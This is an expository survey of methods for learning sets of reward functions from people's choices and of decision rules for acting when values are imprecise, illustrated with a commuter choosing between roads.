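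When Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models for human biases, the larger, more advanced models made more human-like choices in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A model that used its own reasoning as a substitute for a person's could therefore overlook the person's false beliefs, which are among the most common reasons for misreading what someone wants.

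Language models can also choose differently from people. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 30 everyday tasks, and in every task at least some of the models differed significantly from people. For example, three quarters of people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, but most of the models rarely did. Models might misjudge a shopper when they have to fill gaps in what they know about the shopper's choices, though the study doesn't show that they would misjudge someone whose choices they had seen.

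In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can infer a user's values from choices. They showed nine models up to 40 choices in which the user always picked the option that paired one moral value with a superficial feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language. The other option paired a different value with the opposite feature, such as justice with informal language. They then swapped the features and asked which option the user would choose. The models picked the option with the value the user had favoured only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them to follow the value raised this rate, but it stayed below 50%.

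The user's record fits both answers equally well, so the test measures which assumption a model makes. Most people would probably expect someone to care more about avoiding harm than about formality, but these models mostly assumed the reverse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, though the larger models tested scored slightly lower than the smaller ones.

Even a model that had learned human judgement perfectly could be used to settle only the questions on which people agree. Nearly everyone would reject the explanation that a person loves quiet and is perfectly incompetent at getting it. But people disagree about whether someone who skips the gym is failing to do what they want or has changed their mind.

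## How can a set of reward functions be learned instead of one?

Most methods for inferring rewards return a single function, or a distribution over candidates when researchers assume that only one is true. Some newer methods return several utility functions for the same person, or a set of weights. These methods need richer data than a record of single choices, such as which road someone took. They may let people choose more than one option or decline to make a comparison, or they may use demonstrations from several people.

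A learned set of reward functions can represent the observer's ignorance, one person's imprecise values, or differences between people. The mathematics often looks the same in all three cases, so what the set means depends on how researchers collected the data and what they assumed about it.

### Choices that may include several options

Suppose we ask the commuter to list every available road they would be content to take. Benavoli and colleagues developed a method for learning from such lists. They assume that the person has d utility functions, u₁ to u_d, and rejects an option only if another available option scores higher on all of them. Karlson Pfannschmidt and Eyke Hüllermeier had fitted this kind of model with a neural network in 2020.

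If the person makes no mistakes, each list satisfies two conditions:

- No chosen option is better than another chosen option under every utility function.
- For each rejected option, some chosen option is better under every utility function.

To allow for mistakes, Benavoli and colleagues turn these conditions into probabilities. The basic ingredient is the chance that the person judges option o to be better than option v under every utility function:

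D(o, v) = Φ([u₁(o) − u₁(v)]/σ) × … × Φ([u_d(o) − u_d(v)]/σ)

As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the scale of the noise. The likelihood of a list multiplies together two kinds of factor:

- for each pair of chosen options o and v: 1 − D(o, v) − D(v, o)
- for each rejected option v: 1 − Π [1 − D(o, v)], multiplied over the chosen options o

The first factor is the chance that neither chosen option beats the other under every function. The second is the chance that at least one chosen option beats the rejected one.

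For the imprecise commuter, we can use the two utility functions at the ends of the range, w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. The motorway is 1 point worse than the lane under one and 1 point better under the other. If σ = 1, D is Φ(−1) × Φ(1) ≈ 0.13 in each direction, so the commuter lists both roads with probability 1 − 0.13 − 0.13, or about 73%. This probability approaches 100% as the noise shrinks. With only one utility function it would be zero, because Φ(x) and Φ(−x) add up to 1. A single list containing both roads therefore rules out a one-utility model of this kind.

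The method gives each utility function a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over smooth functions, so utilities don't have to be weighted sums of features. The data then narrow this distribution, giving an estimate of each utility function with a margin of error. This separates how many utility functions the person has from how uncertain the observer is about each one, which other methods conflate. In a simulation with two true utility functions, increasing the number of lists from 50 to 150 narrowed the margins of error, but the best-fitting number of functions stayed at two.

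To find that number, the program starts with one function and adds more until its predictions of each list from the others stop improving. Benavoli and colleagues tried this on five engineering data sets, using three measured outcomes in each as the true utilities. The program chose three functions every time.

### Is it better to force a choice?

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated a person with three utility functions. In one version, the person always had to choose between two options, and the options' hidden types determined which function was used, so the choices could be inconsistent. In the other version, the person chose an option only if all three functions agreed, and otherwise kept both. The method that learns several utilities predicted new answers more accurately than three methods that learn from forced choices. Its accuracy rose until the model had three functions and then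 levelled off.

The engineering data gave a similar result. In the 3D-printing data, for example, each option was a combination of six printer settings, and the outcomes were roughness, strength and elongation. One option beat another only if it was better on all three. For the methods that need a winner, the researchers settled the remaining pairs by coin toss or by a majority of the three outcomes. These are the shares of new answers that the methods predicted correctly, using the best of the three forced-choice methods in each case:

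| Data set | Both options allowed | Majority picks a winner | Coin toss picks a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | 90% | 87% | 74% |
| EDM | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| Jura | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| Slump | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| Vehicle | 93% | 90% | 80% |

Part of the gap in the last column was inevitable, because no method can predict a coin toss. The researchers also computed the choices from the measurements, using the same rule that their model assumes, rather than collecting them from people. The results are good evidence that the method can recover several utility functions where they exist, but they don't show that people have several.

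A person can also have several utility functions for different reasons. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a laptop buyer who cares about both speed and weight, or who doesn't yet know whether they will use the laptop for simulations or office work. Their model treats the two cases alike. Asking the buyer again once they know their plans would help to tell the cases apart, because settling the plans should shorten only the uncertain buyer's list.

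A person with one utility function may also keep two options because they can't perceive the difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* represents this with a threshold σ, where the person keeps both options if their values differ by no more than σ. A commuter with an exact weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6 points would keep both the improved motorway (5.5) and the lane (5.0), as the imprecise commuter does. But they would also keep both the improved and the original motorway, which differ by 0.5 points, whereas the imprecise commuter would reject the original.

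A person's choice among three roads can show whether their values are conflicting or imprecise, but only if they follow certain rules for choosing. Under the rule that Benavoli and colleagues use, the commuter torn between weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would keep the road that scores 5.4 for both speed and quiet, because neither of the other roads beats it at both weights. Someone who accepted every weight in between would also keep it. The 2025 paper also considers a rule by which a person keeps only options that are best under at least one of their utility functions. The conflicted commuter would then drop the 5.4 road and the other would keep it, so an observer could tell them apart.

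### Comparisons with four answers

Researchers training a reward model on comparisons commonly discard the pairs that people say they can't compare, as Paul Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) object that these answers show where a person's objectives conflict. They propose comparison-based reinforcement learning, in which people can say that one trajectory is better than, worse than or as good as another, or that they can't compare the two.

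They cite two psychological findings in support of keeping the last two answers separate. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people postpone decisions more often when the options conflict, and Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are similarly attractive.

The model generalises the Bradley–Terry formula to several utility functions. Let δ₁ to δ_d be how much better the first option is than the second under each function. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

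- **Better:** (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- **Worse:** −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- **Equally good:** α
- **Cannot compare:** γ√d × SD(δ) + β

SD(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when the utility functions disagree. The conflict sensitivity γ sets how strongly disagreement leads the person to answer "cannot compare". The numbers α and β set how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable in general.

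The commuter's two extreme utility functions give an example with γ = 2, α = 0.5 and β = 0. The motorway's utility minus the lane's is −1 under one function and +1 under the other. These differences add up to zero, so "better" and "worse" both score 0. Their standard deviation is 1, so "cannot compare" scores 2 × √2 × 1 ≈ 2.83. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, which add up to 20.57. "Cannot compare" therefore has a probability of 16.92/20.57, or about 82%.

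But a sensitivity of 2 causes trouble elsewhere. A motorway with a speed score of 12 beats the lane by 0.6 points at w = 0.4 and by 3.4 at w = 0.6. The commuter should prefer it, since it is better at every acceptable weight, but the model still makes "cannot compare" by far the likeliest answer:

| Motorway compared with the lane | γ | Better | Worse | Equally good | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
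| Original, (8, 2) | 2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| Original, (8, 2) | 0.7 | 16% | 16% | 26% | 42% |
| Very fast, (12, 2) | 2 | 12% | 0.2% | 3% | 85% |
| Very fast, (12, 2) | 0.7 | 56% | 1% | 13% | 30% |

This happens because a standard deviation measures disagreement about the size of a difference as well as its direction. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two utility functions, keeping γ below 1/√2 (about 0.71) prevents the failure. "Better" is then always more likely than "cannot compare" when an option is at least as good under both functions and better under one. With four or more functions, no value of γ both prevents the failure and makes "cannot compare" the most likely answer for every extreme conflict.

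### Why fitting the model is difficult

A program fits such a model by minimising a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability of people's answers under the model. Fitting is easiest when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), because then any low point the program reaches is the lowest. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more utility functions, no sensible model of the four answers has a loss that is convex in the utility differences.

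"Sensible" here means that the most likely answer is "better" when the first option is enormously better under every function, "worse" when it is enormously worse under every function, and "equally good" when both options have the same reward under every function. When each option is enormously better under some function, the most likely answer must be "cannot compare".

The proof considers pairs whose differences are x and −x, as x runs from very negative to very positive. It relies on the fact that a convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat. Suppose that the loss for every answer is convex:

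1. "Cannot compare" is the likeliest of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4. Its loss therefore levels off at both ends and must be flat, which means that its probability is the same number, p, all along the line.
2. In the middle, where x = 0, "equally good" must be likelier than p. Since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, p is below 1/2.
3. The probability of "equally good" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would prevent it from being higher in the middle than at that end, where it is below p. That would contradict step 2.
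4. At each end, "better" and "worse" must share the remaining probability, 1 − p, which is more than half. Each of them is below p, so neither can be zero. Their losses therefore level off too, and their probabilities are also flat.
5. The three flat probabilities already add up to 1 at the ends, so they leave nothing for "equally good" in the middle. This contradicts step 2 again.

A program can therefore settle on a fit that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. More data doesn't necessarily help, because Drago and colleagues' guarantee for such fits includes an error term that depends on how often people answer "cannot compare", not on the number of comparisons. They describe a way to find the best fit for two utility functions by solving a limited number of convex problems, but leave an efficient method for three as an open problem.

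### What four answers can identify

Even unlimited data can't fully determine the utility functions. Drago and colleagues show that the answers identify the sum of the functions, but identify the disagreement between them only up to an unknown scale, because doubling all the disagreements and halving γ leaves every probability unchanged. With two functions, the only other ambiguity is which function is which, but with three or more, infinitely many different sets of functions fit equally well.

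For the commuter, this means that the answers reveal the middle of the range of weights but not its width. These three people would give the same answers, with the same probabilities, about every pair of roads:

| Extreme weights | Conflict sensitivity | Motorway minus lane | Score for "cannot compare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 2 | −1 and +1 | 2.83 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | −2 and +2 | 2.83 |
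| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | −4 and +4 | 2.83 |

An observer couldn't distinguish slightly imprecise values from the severe conflict between the parent's weight and the patient's. Requiring γ to be below 0.71 wouldn't solve the problem, because it would imply that the range runs at least from 0.22 to 0.78 and so exclude the narrower range by assumption.

The choices of someone who never made mistakes would reveal the width directly. If we kept raising the motorway's speed score, a commuter whose lowest acceptable weight was 0.4 would start to prefer the motorway to the lane when the score reached 10.5, while one whose lowest weight was 0.1 would switch at 48. Noise blurs these boundaries, so the observer needs either independent evidence about the noise or a different kind of question. Drago and colleagues describe a method by Ni Mu and others in which people receive a set of weights and say which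 option is better under them. This resolves the ambiguity, but it requires people to apply numerical weights to their own judgements.

The learned functions can still be useful for planning. With two functions, if the observer doesn't set γ too low, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned functions is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three functions, another policy may do better on all three true functions, but the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most a quarter of the widest range of any one function.

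All of this assumes the observer knows how many utility functions the person has. The order dimension is the smallest number of functions that exactly reproduces a finite set of errorless comparisons. Deciding whether three functions are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For the commuter, two are always enough, one for each end of the range of weights. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the general problem by looking for the number that predicts best, which may not be the minimum.

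Drago and colleagues interpret their set of reward functions as conflict within one person. They acknowledge that a person may also answer "cannot compare" because the question is ambiguous or information is missing, but they set those cases aside. Follow-up questions that supply the missing information could test whether the answer reflects conflict. They illustrate the method only in a simulated grid world, so we don't yet know how closely people's answers follow the model.

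### Demonstrations from several imperfect people

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use demonstrations from several people, none of whom needs to be an expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a number ε_k, the most by which their behaviour is supposed to fall short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function R that satisfies

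(best possible value under R) − (value of demonstrator k's behaviour under R) ≤ ε_k

for all the demonstrators at once.

Suppose one colleague always takes the motorway, another always takes the lane, and we know that each loses at most 1 point per trip. The motorway is 10w − 5 points better than the lane, so the motorway driver's choice implies 5 − 10w ≤ 1, or w ≥ 0.4, and the lane driver's choice implies 10w − 5 ≤ 1, or w ≤ 0.6. Every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is consistent with both drivers' choices.

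This range is the same as the imprecise commuter's, but here it represents ignorance about which reward function is the true one. Kim and colleagues assume that everyone shares one true reward function and that people differ only in how well they pursue it. Their set is therefore a feasible reward set.

They prove two results about when the set comes close to the rewards that fit ideal behaviour. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost optimally. The second needs no good demonstrator, but requires every seriously wrong reward function to violate at least one demonstrator's limit. Accurate limits are therefore valuable. If w is really 0.6, the lane driver loses exactly 1 point per trip, so their limit excludes all higher weights. The motorway driver loses nothing, so a limit of 1 point is looser than necessary and leaves weights down to 0.4 in the set.

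The set still contains useless reward functions, such as one that rewards everything equally. So the program finally picks the single function that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline, such as random behaviour.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew only a single portal. The figures show how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

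| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled demonstrators | Shared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled demonstrators | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Shared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method learned almost nothing from the demonstrators who each knew one portal, because it gave high rewards to whatever they did often, including their shared mistakes. The new method could combine what each of them did well.

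The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The researchers measured how often the learned score ranked a perfect solution above a nearly correct one. The new method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

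These tasks have correct answers, so it is reasonable to treat differences between demonstrators as differences in skill, but commuters may want different things. If we wrongly assumed that both colleagues made no mistakes and shared one reward function, the only weight left would be 0.5, even if their true weights were 0.9 and 0.1. The error could show up when the road with 5.4 points opened. If one colleague stayed on the motorway and the other stayed on the lane, no single weight would fit both choices, because the first requires w to be at least about 0.57 and the second requires it to be at most 0.4.

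An empty set means that an assumption is wrong, but doesn't identify which one. Watching each person choose among many roads could help, because someone with different values should behave consistently with their own weight, while a less skilled driver should improve with advice or practice. The limits may also be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting them by trial and error, but with a generous limit, a real difference in values can be mistaken for incompetence.

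### A cone of weights

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume the observer already knows how well each policy does on each objective and has to learn only how the person weighs the objectives. They call this multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning, although they learn from noisy comparisons between two options rather than from demonstrations.

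The result is a cone of weights, which is a set that contains every positive multiple of its members. A cone is suitable because doubling all the weights doesn't change which policy is best. The program repeatedly draws random samples of the comparisons and fits a set of weights to each sample. It then builds a cone from these weights, computes the best policy for various weights inside it, and discards any policy that another beats on the objectives.

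They tried this on a simulated thermostat that balanced energy saving against comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. A comparison with fitting a single set of weights is more revealing:

| Method | Error in the weights | Diversity of policies |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.139 | 0 |
| Cone of weights | 0.136 | 0.332 |

The cone improved the estimated weights very little. Its main advantage was that it produced a range of policies, but the simulated person had one true set of weights, so this range came from sampling error. Cherukuri and Lala's definitions allow a set of acceptable weights, but their theory also assumes that a single set of weights governs the comparisons. They prove that halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons, so with enough data the cone should narrow towards those weights.

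Applied to a commuter with imprecise values, the method would therefore fail as Bayesian IRL does, by converging on a single weight as the record grew. Cherukuri and Lala's main guarantee is also one-sided, because it requires every weight in the estimated cone to be close to an acceptable one, but not every acceptable weight to be close to one in the estimate. An estimate of exactly 0.5 would satisfy the guarantee for the imprecise commuter while missing almost the whole range of acceptable weights.

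To find out whether a cone represents more than ignorance, a researcher could collect more data and see whether the cone keeps shrinking. But shrinkage alone wouldn't show that the person's values were precise, because forced choices can make imprecise values look exact. The researcher would also need to let people decline to compare options.

### Shared values, different weights

A set can also describe a population. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much each person cares about it. They learn these in two steps:

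1. **Learn what each value means.** Experts compare trajectories with respect to one value at a time, such as which route is more sustainable. The program learns a separate reward function for each value.
2. **Learn each person's weights.** The program observes the trajectories a person chooses and finds the weighted sum of those reward functions that best explains them.

Their running example has two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability gives the city route 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. This driver takes the highway because its advantage in sustainability outweighs the city route's advantage in efficiency. The city route wins only if efficiency counts at least 2.7 times as much as sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez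 and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units in which the values are measured.

Comparing trajectories on one value at a time produces information that may never come from ordinary choices. Experts could judge which roads keep more traffic away from schools, even if a commuter's daily choice never involves a school. The program could then learn what that concern means, but not how much weight the commuter gives it.

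The set of weights here represents differences between people. The model assumes that each person has a complete ranking and describes it with exact weights, so it cannot represent someone with imprecise values. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. One person may think that a fair division of work gives everyone the same amount, while another may think that it balances what each person gives and receives. A program that assumed a shared meaning could mistake this disagreement for a difference in weights. Putting the questions about individual values to each person, as well as to the experts, would expose the mistake.

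Researchers can also learn how preferences differ between groups. Drago and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Ryan Bahlous-Boldi and others that treats each annotator group's preferences as a separate objective. As with individuals, a set learned this way may hide imprecision within each group.

### An ensemble with a unanimity rule

Wang doubted that most people could reliably report incommensurability, and proposes having the machine detect it instead, using an ensemble of reward models. One option counts as better than another only if every model gives it a higher score. If the models rank the two options differently, the machine treats them as incommensurable.

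Three models with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would together reproduce the imprecise commuter's answers to the small improvement test, which a single reward function can't do.

It is difficult to make the models differ where the person's values are imprecise. Developers often train ensembles on the same data from different random starting points. But if the commuter with imprecise values split their forced choices evenly between the motorway and the lane, all the models would learn a weight close to 0.5, and their agreement would be as misleading as a single model's estimate.

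Requiring unanimity also makes the ensemble sensitive to individual models' errors. Suppose each of ten models has an independent 5% chance of misranking two options when one is clearly better. All ten would rank them correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and in almost every other case the machine would wrongly treat the options as incommensurable. Adding models would make this worse. Requiring only nine of the ten to agree would reduce these errors, but the machine might then ignore a weighting that the person considers acceptable.

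What a disagreement means depends on how the developer trained the models:

| Source of the differences between models | What disagreement represents | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting points, with the same data | Ignorance or training error | Collect more choices of the disputed kind and see whether the models converge |
| A different person's choices for each model | Differences between people | See whether each person ranks the disputed options firmly and consistently |
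| A different weighting that one person accepts for each model | Imprecise or conflicting values | Give the person more information and see whether they still accept the different rankings |

The last kind of ensemble would suit the imprecise commuter. But to train it, the developer would first have to find out which weightings the commuter accepts, and even unlimited comparisons with four answers may not reveal how wide that range is.

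## How should a machine act on a set of reward functions?

A car driving the imprecise commuter to work must choose a road, even though the commuter accepts any weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6 and different weights in that range favour different roads. Decision theorists have long studied a similar problem: how to choose between bets without knowing the exact odds. The ranking of the bets depends on the odds, just as the ranking of the roads depends on the weight. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main rules for choosing such bets, and these rules also apply to sets of reward functions.

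### Five rules and three roads

Suppose there is also a middle route, which scores 5 for speed and 4.2 for quiet. Its reward is 4.2 + 0.8w. The car could use any of these rules:

- **Maximality:** reject an option only if a single rival beats it under every function in the set.
- **E-admissibility:** keep an option only if it is best under at least one function.
- **Minimax regret:** choose the option whose greatest regret under any function is smallest.
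- **Maximin:** choose the option whose lowest reward under any function is highest.
- **Averaging:** choose the option with the highest average reward across the set.

Checking the two ends of the range is enough to find each road's worst case:

| Road | Reward at w = 0.4 | Reward at w = 0.6 | Greatest regret | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Lane (3, 7) | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
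| Middle route (5, 4.2) | 4.52 | 4.68 | 0.92 | 4.6 |

Under maximality, all three roads are acceptable. The middle route is better than the motorway at a weight of 0.4 and better than the lane at a weight of 0.6, so neither of them beats it at every weight. E-admissibility rules out the middle route, because at every weight one of the other roads is better. Minimax regret selects the middle route, with a greatest regret of 0.92, and maximin selects the lane, whose reward never falls below 4.6. Averaging produces a tie between the motorway and the lane.

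Troffaes finds the same kind of disagreement between decision rules in a choice among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. At each possible chance of heads, at least one other bet has a higher expected payoff, so E-admissibility rules out the sure payment. Maximality keeps it because no single bet has a higher expected payoff across the whole range, and maximin selects it.

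Any option that passes E-admissibility also passes maximality, provided we have first removed any option that another matches or beats under every reward function in the set. Both rules respond sensibly to learning, because narrowing the set can only remove options from the list of permitted ones. Maximin usually selects a single option even when the observer knows nothing, which hides how little the set tells us about which option is best.

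The best rule depends partly on what the set represents. If the commuter has one true weight and the car doesn't know it, minimax regret limits how much the commuter can lose from the car's ignorance. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the rule as a game. The machine picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function in the feasible set that makes the policy look worst:

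minimise over π: max over R of [ V_R(best policy for R) − V_R(π) ]

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same definition to a finite set of MDPs that may also differ in their transition probabilities, which would suit a car when the frequency of motorway jams is unknown.

The argument is weaker when the commuter accepts every weight in the range, because there is then no wrong weight for the middle route to protect them against. Whichever weight they used, they would have a reason to take a road other than the middle route. E-admissibility therefore seems a better fit for a permissible reward set, although it still leaves the car with two roads to choose between.

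Oddly, minimax regret can also change the car's choice when a road it wasn't going to take closes. If the lane closes, the motorway's greatest regret falls to 0.12, while the middle route's is still 0.92, so the car should switch to the motorway.

### When the machine can toss a coin

Allowing a policy to choose at random changes some of the results. A fair coin toss between the motorway and the lane has an average reward of 4.9 at w = 0.4 and 5.1 at w = 0.6, so it beats the middle route at every weight. Including the toss as an option therefore rules out the middle route under maximality too. The toss's greatest regret is only 0.5. Under maximin, a different gamble is best: taking the motorway 40% of the time, which averages exactly 5.0 at every weight.

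These results depend on judging a gamble by its average reward. Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, the toss gives the car no reason to reject the middle route, because the commuter doesn't prefer either possible outcome of the toss to the middle route.

Other cases suggest that looking only at where the person ends up is too permissive. Suppose two buses leave from the commuter's street. A hidden coin toss has sent one by the motorway and the other by the lane, and Bus A also serves free coffee, worth a fraction of a point. Both buses have the same chance of taking each road, so it seems obvious that the commuter should take Bus A. But if Bus A takes the motorway, the choice is between the motorway with coffee and the lane, which the commuter can't rank, and they can't rank the outcomes if Bus A takes the lane either. The commuter can therefore be certain that Bus B won't leave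 them with anything they like less than what Bus A would have given them.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that people should take Bus A in cases like this, and rejects the principle that would permit Bus B. A machine that applies maximality to average rewards correctly chooses Bus A, because the coffee raises that bus's average under every function. Lederman constructs a theory that keeps both Negative Dominance and the principle that favours Bus A, so rejecting averages doesn't rule out choosing Bus A for its free coffee.

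### Which rules depend on the units?

The commuter's two weights add up to 1, but this is only a convention. We could instead count a point of quiet as 1 and a point of speed as w/(1 − w), which runs from about 0.67 to 1.5. Or we could count a point of speed as 1 and let the value of quiet vary. At any given weight, the roads would stay in the same order and the gaps between them would stay in proportion. Maximality and E-admissibility would therefore give the same answers as before, but the other three rules would not:

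| Units | Minimax regret | Maximin | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights add up to 1 | Middle route | Lane | Motorway and lane tie |
| A point of quiet counts as 1 | Motorway | Lane | Motorway |
| A point of speed counts as 1 | Lane | Motorway | Lane |

To make a point of quiet count as 1, we divide every reward by 1 − w. This multiplies the rewards by 2.5 at w = 0.6 but only by about 1.7 at w = 0.4. Taking the lane when the motorway is better then gives a regret of up to 2.5 points, while taking the motorway when the lane is better gives at most 1.7, so the motorway is the minimax-regret choice.

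Another weakness of maximin is that its choice can change even when the gaps between the roads' scores stay the same. Adding 1 point to every road at w = 0.4 and nothing at w = 0.6 would switch its choice from the lane to the motorway. This wouldn't change the choice under regret or averaging, which depends only on the gaps.

An ideal expert's behaviour doesn't reveal the units of the reward functions inferred from it. A developer who applies one of these three rules therefore has to choose the units, and that choice can determine which road the car takes.

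A machine could also compare two roads by the share of acceptable weights at which one beats the other. A commenter on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* doubts that anyone has shown maximality to be the only or most plausible rule for sets, and thinks graded alternatives are worth exploring. But the improved motorway beats the lane at 73% of the weights if we spread the possibilities evenly over w, and at 80% if we spread them evenly over the value of speed relative to quiet, from 0.67 to 1.5, so using shares requires a justified way of counting the weights.

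### Can permitted steps add up to a loss?

Maximality and E-admissibility often leave several options, and choosing freely among them can leave a person worse off after a series of decisions. Suppose the car manages the commuter's road passes and holds one for the improved motorway. It receives an offer to swap that pass for one to the lane. The commuter can't rank the two roads, so the rules permit the swap. The car then receives an offer to swap the lane pass for one to the original motorway, which the commuter can't rank against the lane either. If the car accepts both offers, the commuter ends up with a road that is slower than the one they started with and no quieter. They lose between 0.4 and 0.6 points per trip, depending on the weight.

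This is a version of the money-pump argument. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson argues that such exploitation shows that the preferences are irrational, and defends completeness in the same way.

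The commuter's case is less damaging than the professor's, because the rules permit the swaps but never require them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes being forced into a sure loss from being free to accept one. But a useful machine should avoid the loss in either case. If the car tossed a coin to decide on each offer, it would make both swaps a quarter of the time.

One reply is that the machine could remember what it gave up and never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping the improved motorway for the lane, it would refuse the original motorway. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a similar objection to the standard argument, in which the person treats each trade as if it were the last instead of considering the whole series.

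Gustafsson agrees that a convincing money pump must work on someone who knows every offer in advance, and he designs some that do. But he also assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available. The improved motorway is no longer available when the second offer is made. Someone with the same values who had held the lane pass all along could accept that offer. It seems strange that the car must refuse it because of an option that neither can now have.

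*There are no coherence theorems* points out that a money pump proves nothing without substantive assumptions, such as the assumption that an agent ignores past options. It also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that advanced artificial agents will have them. Even if a perfectly rational person would ignore past options, a developer can build a machine that takes them into account.

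The policy needs limits. Suppose the car takes the lane on Monday, when the improved motorway is open, but on Tuesday the improved motorway is closed. Applied literally, the policy would rule out the original motorway on Tuesday, although taking it would lose nothing. It makes more sense to compare whole plans within one series of decisions. The car could keep the improved motorway, swap it for the lane, or swap it for the lane and then swap the lane for the original motorway. The last plan is worse than the first at every weight, so the car can reject it at the start and choose either of the others.

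*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which a machine chooses among plans that are acceptable at the time of choice. The rule adapts one that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) for people with incomplete preferences.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule makes the machine narrow its preferences at the first step instead of preventing this. A car that swaps the improved motorway for the lane and then refuses the original motorway behaves like one with an exact weight of 0.42. This is harmless for a single series of swaps, since 0.42 is an acceptable weight. It would matter more if the car treated its arbitrary choice as evidence of what the commuter wanted.

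Treating unranked roads as equally good would not avoid the problem, because the small improvement test rules that out. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

### When is it worth asking?

A machine that can't rank its options could also do nothing, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, do research to break the tie, or ask a person. Eckersley lists these responses in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), and thinks none is ideal but some will be workable in each application.

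Asking is most clearly worthwhile when the person has a precise value but the machine is uncertain what it is. Suppose that, given the car's information, the commuter's true weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If the car chooses a road without asking, the expected reward is 5.0 for either road. If it asks and the commuter makes no mistakes, they will choose the lane if their weight is 0.4 and the motorway if it is 0.6, which raises the expected reward to 5.5.

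*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves a general version of this for the game in which a machine can carry out a plan, do nothing or defer to the person. In this "assistance game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised, the machine's only aim is to do well by the person's utility function:

| Machine's knowledge of the person's utility function | Person makes no mistakes | Person sometimes chooses the worse option |
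|---|---|---|
| Certain | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Uncertain | Deferring is always at least as good | It depends |

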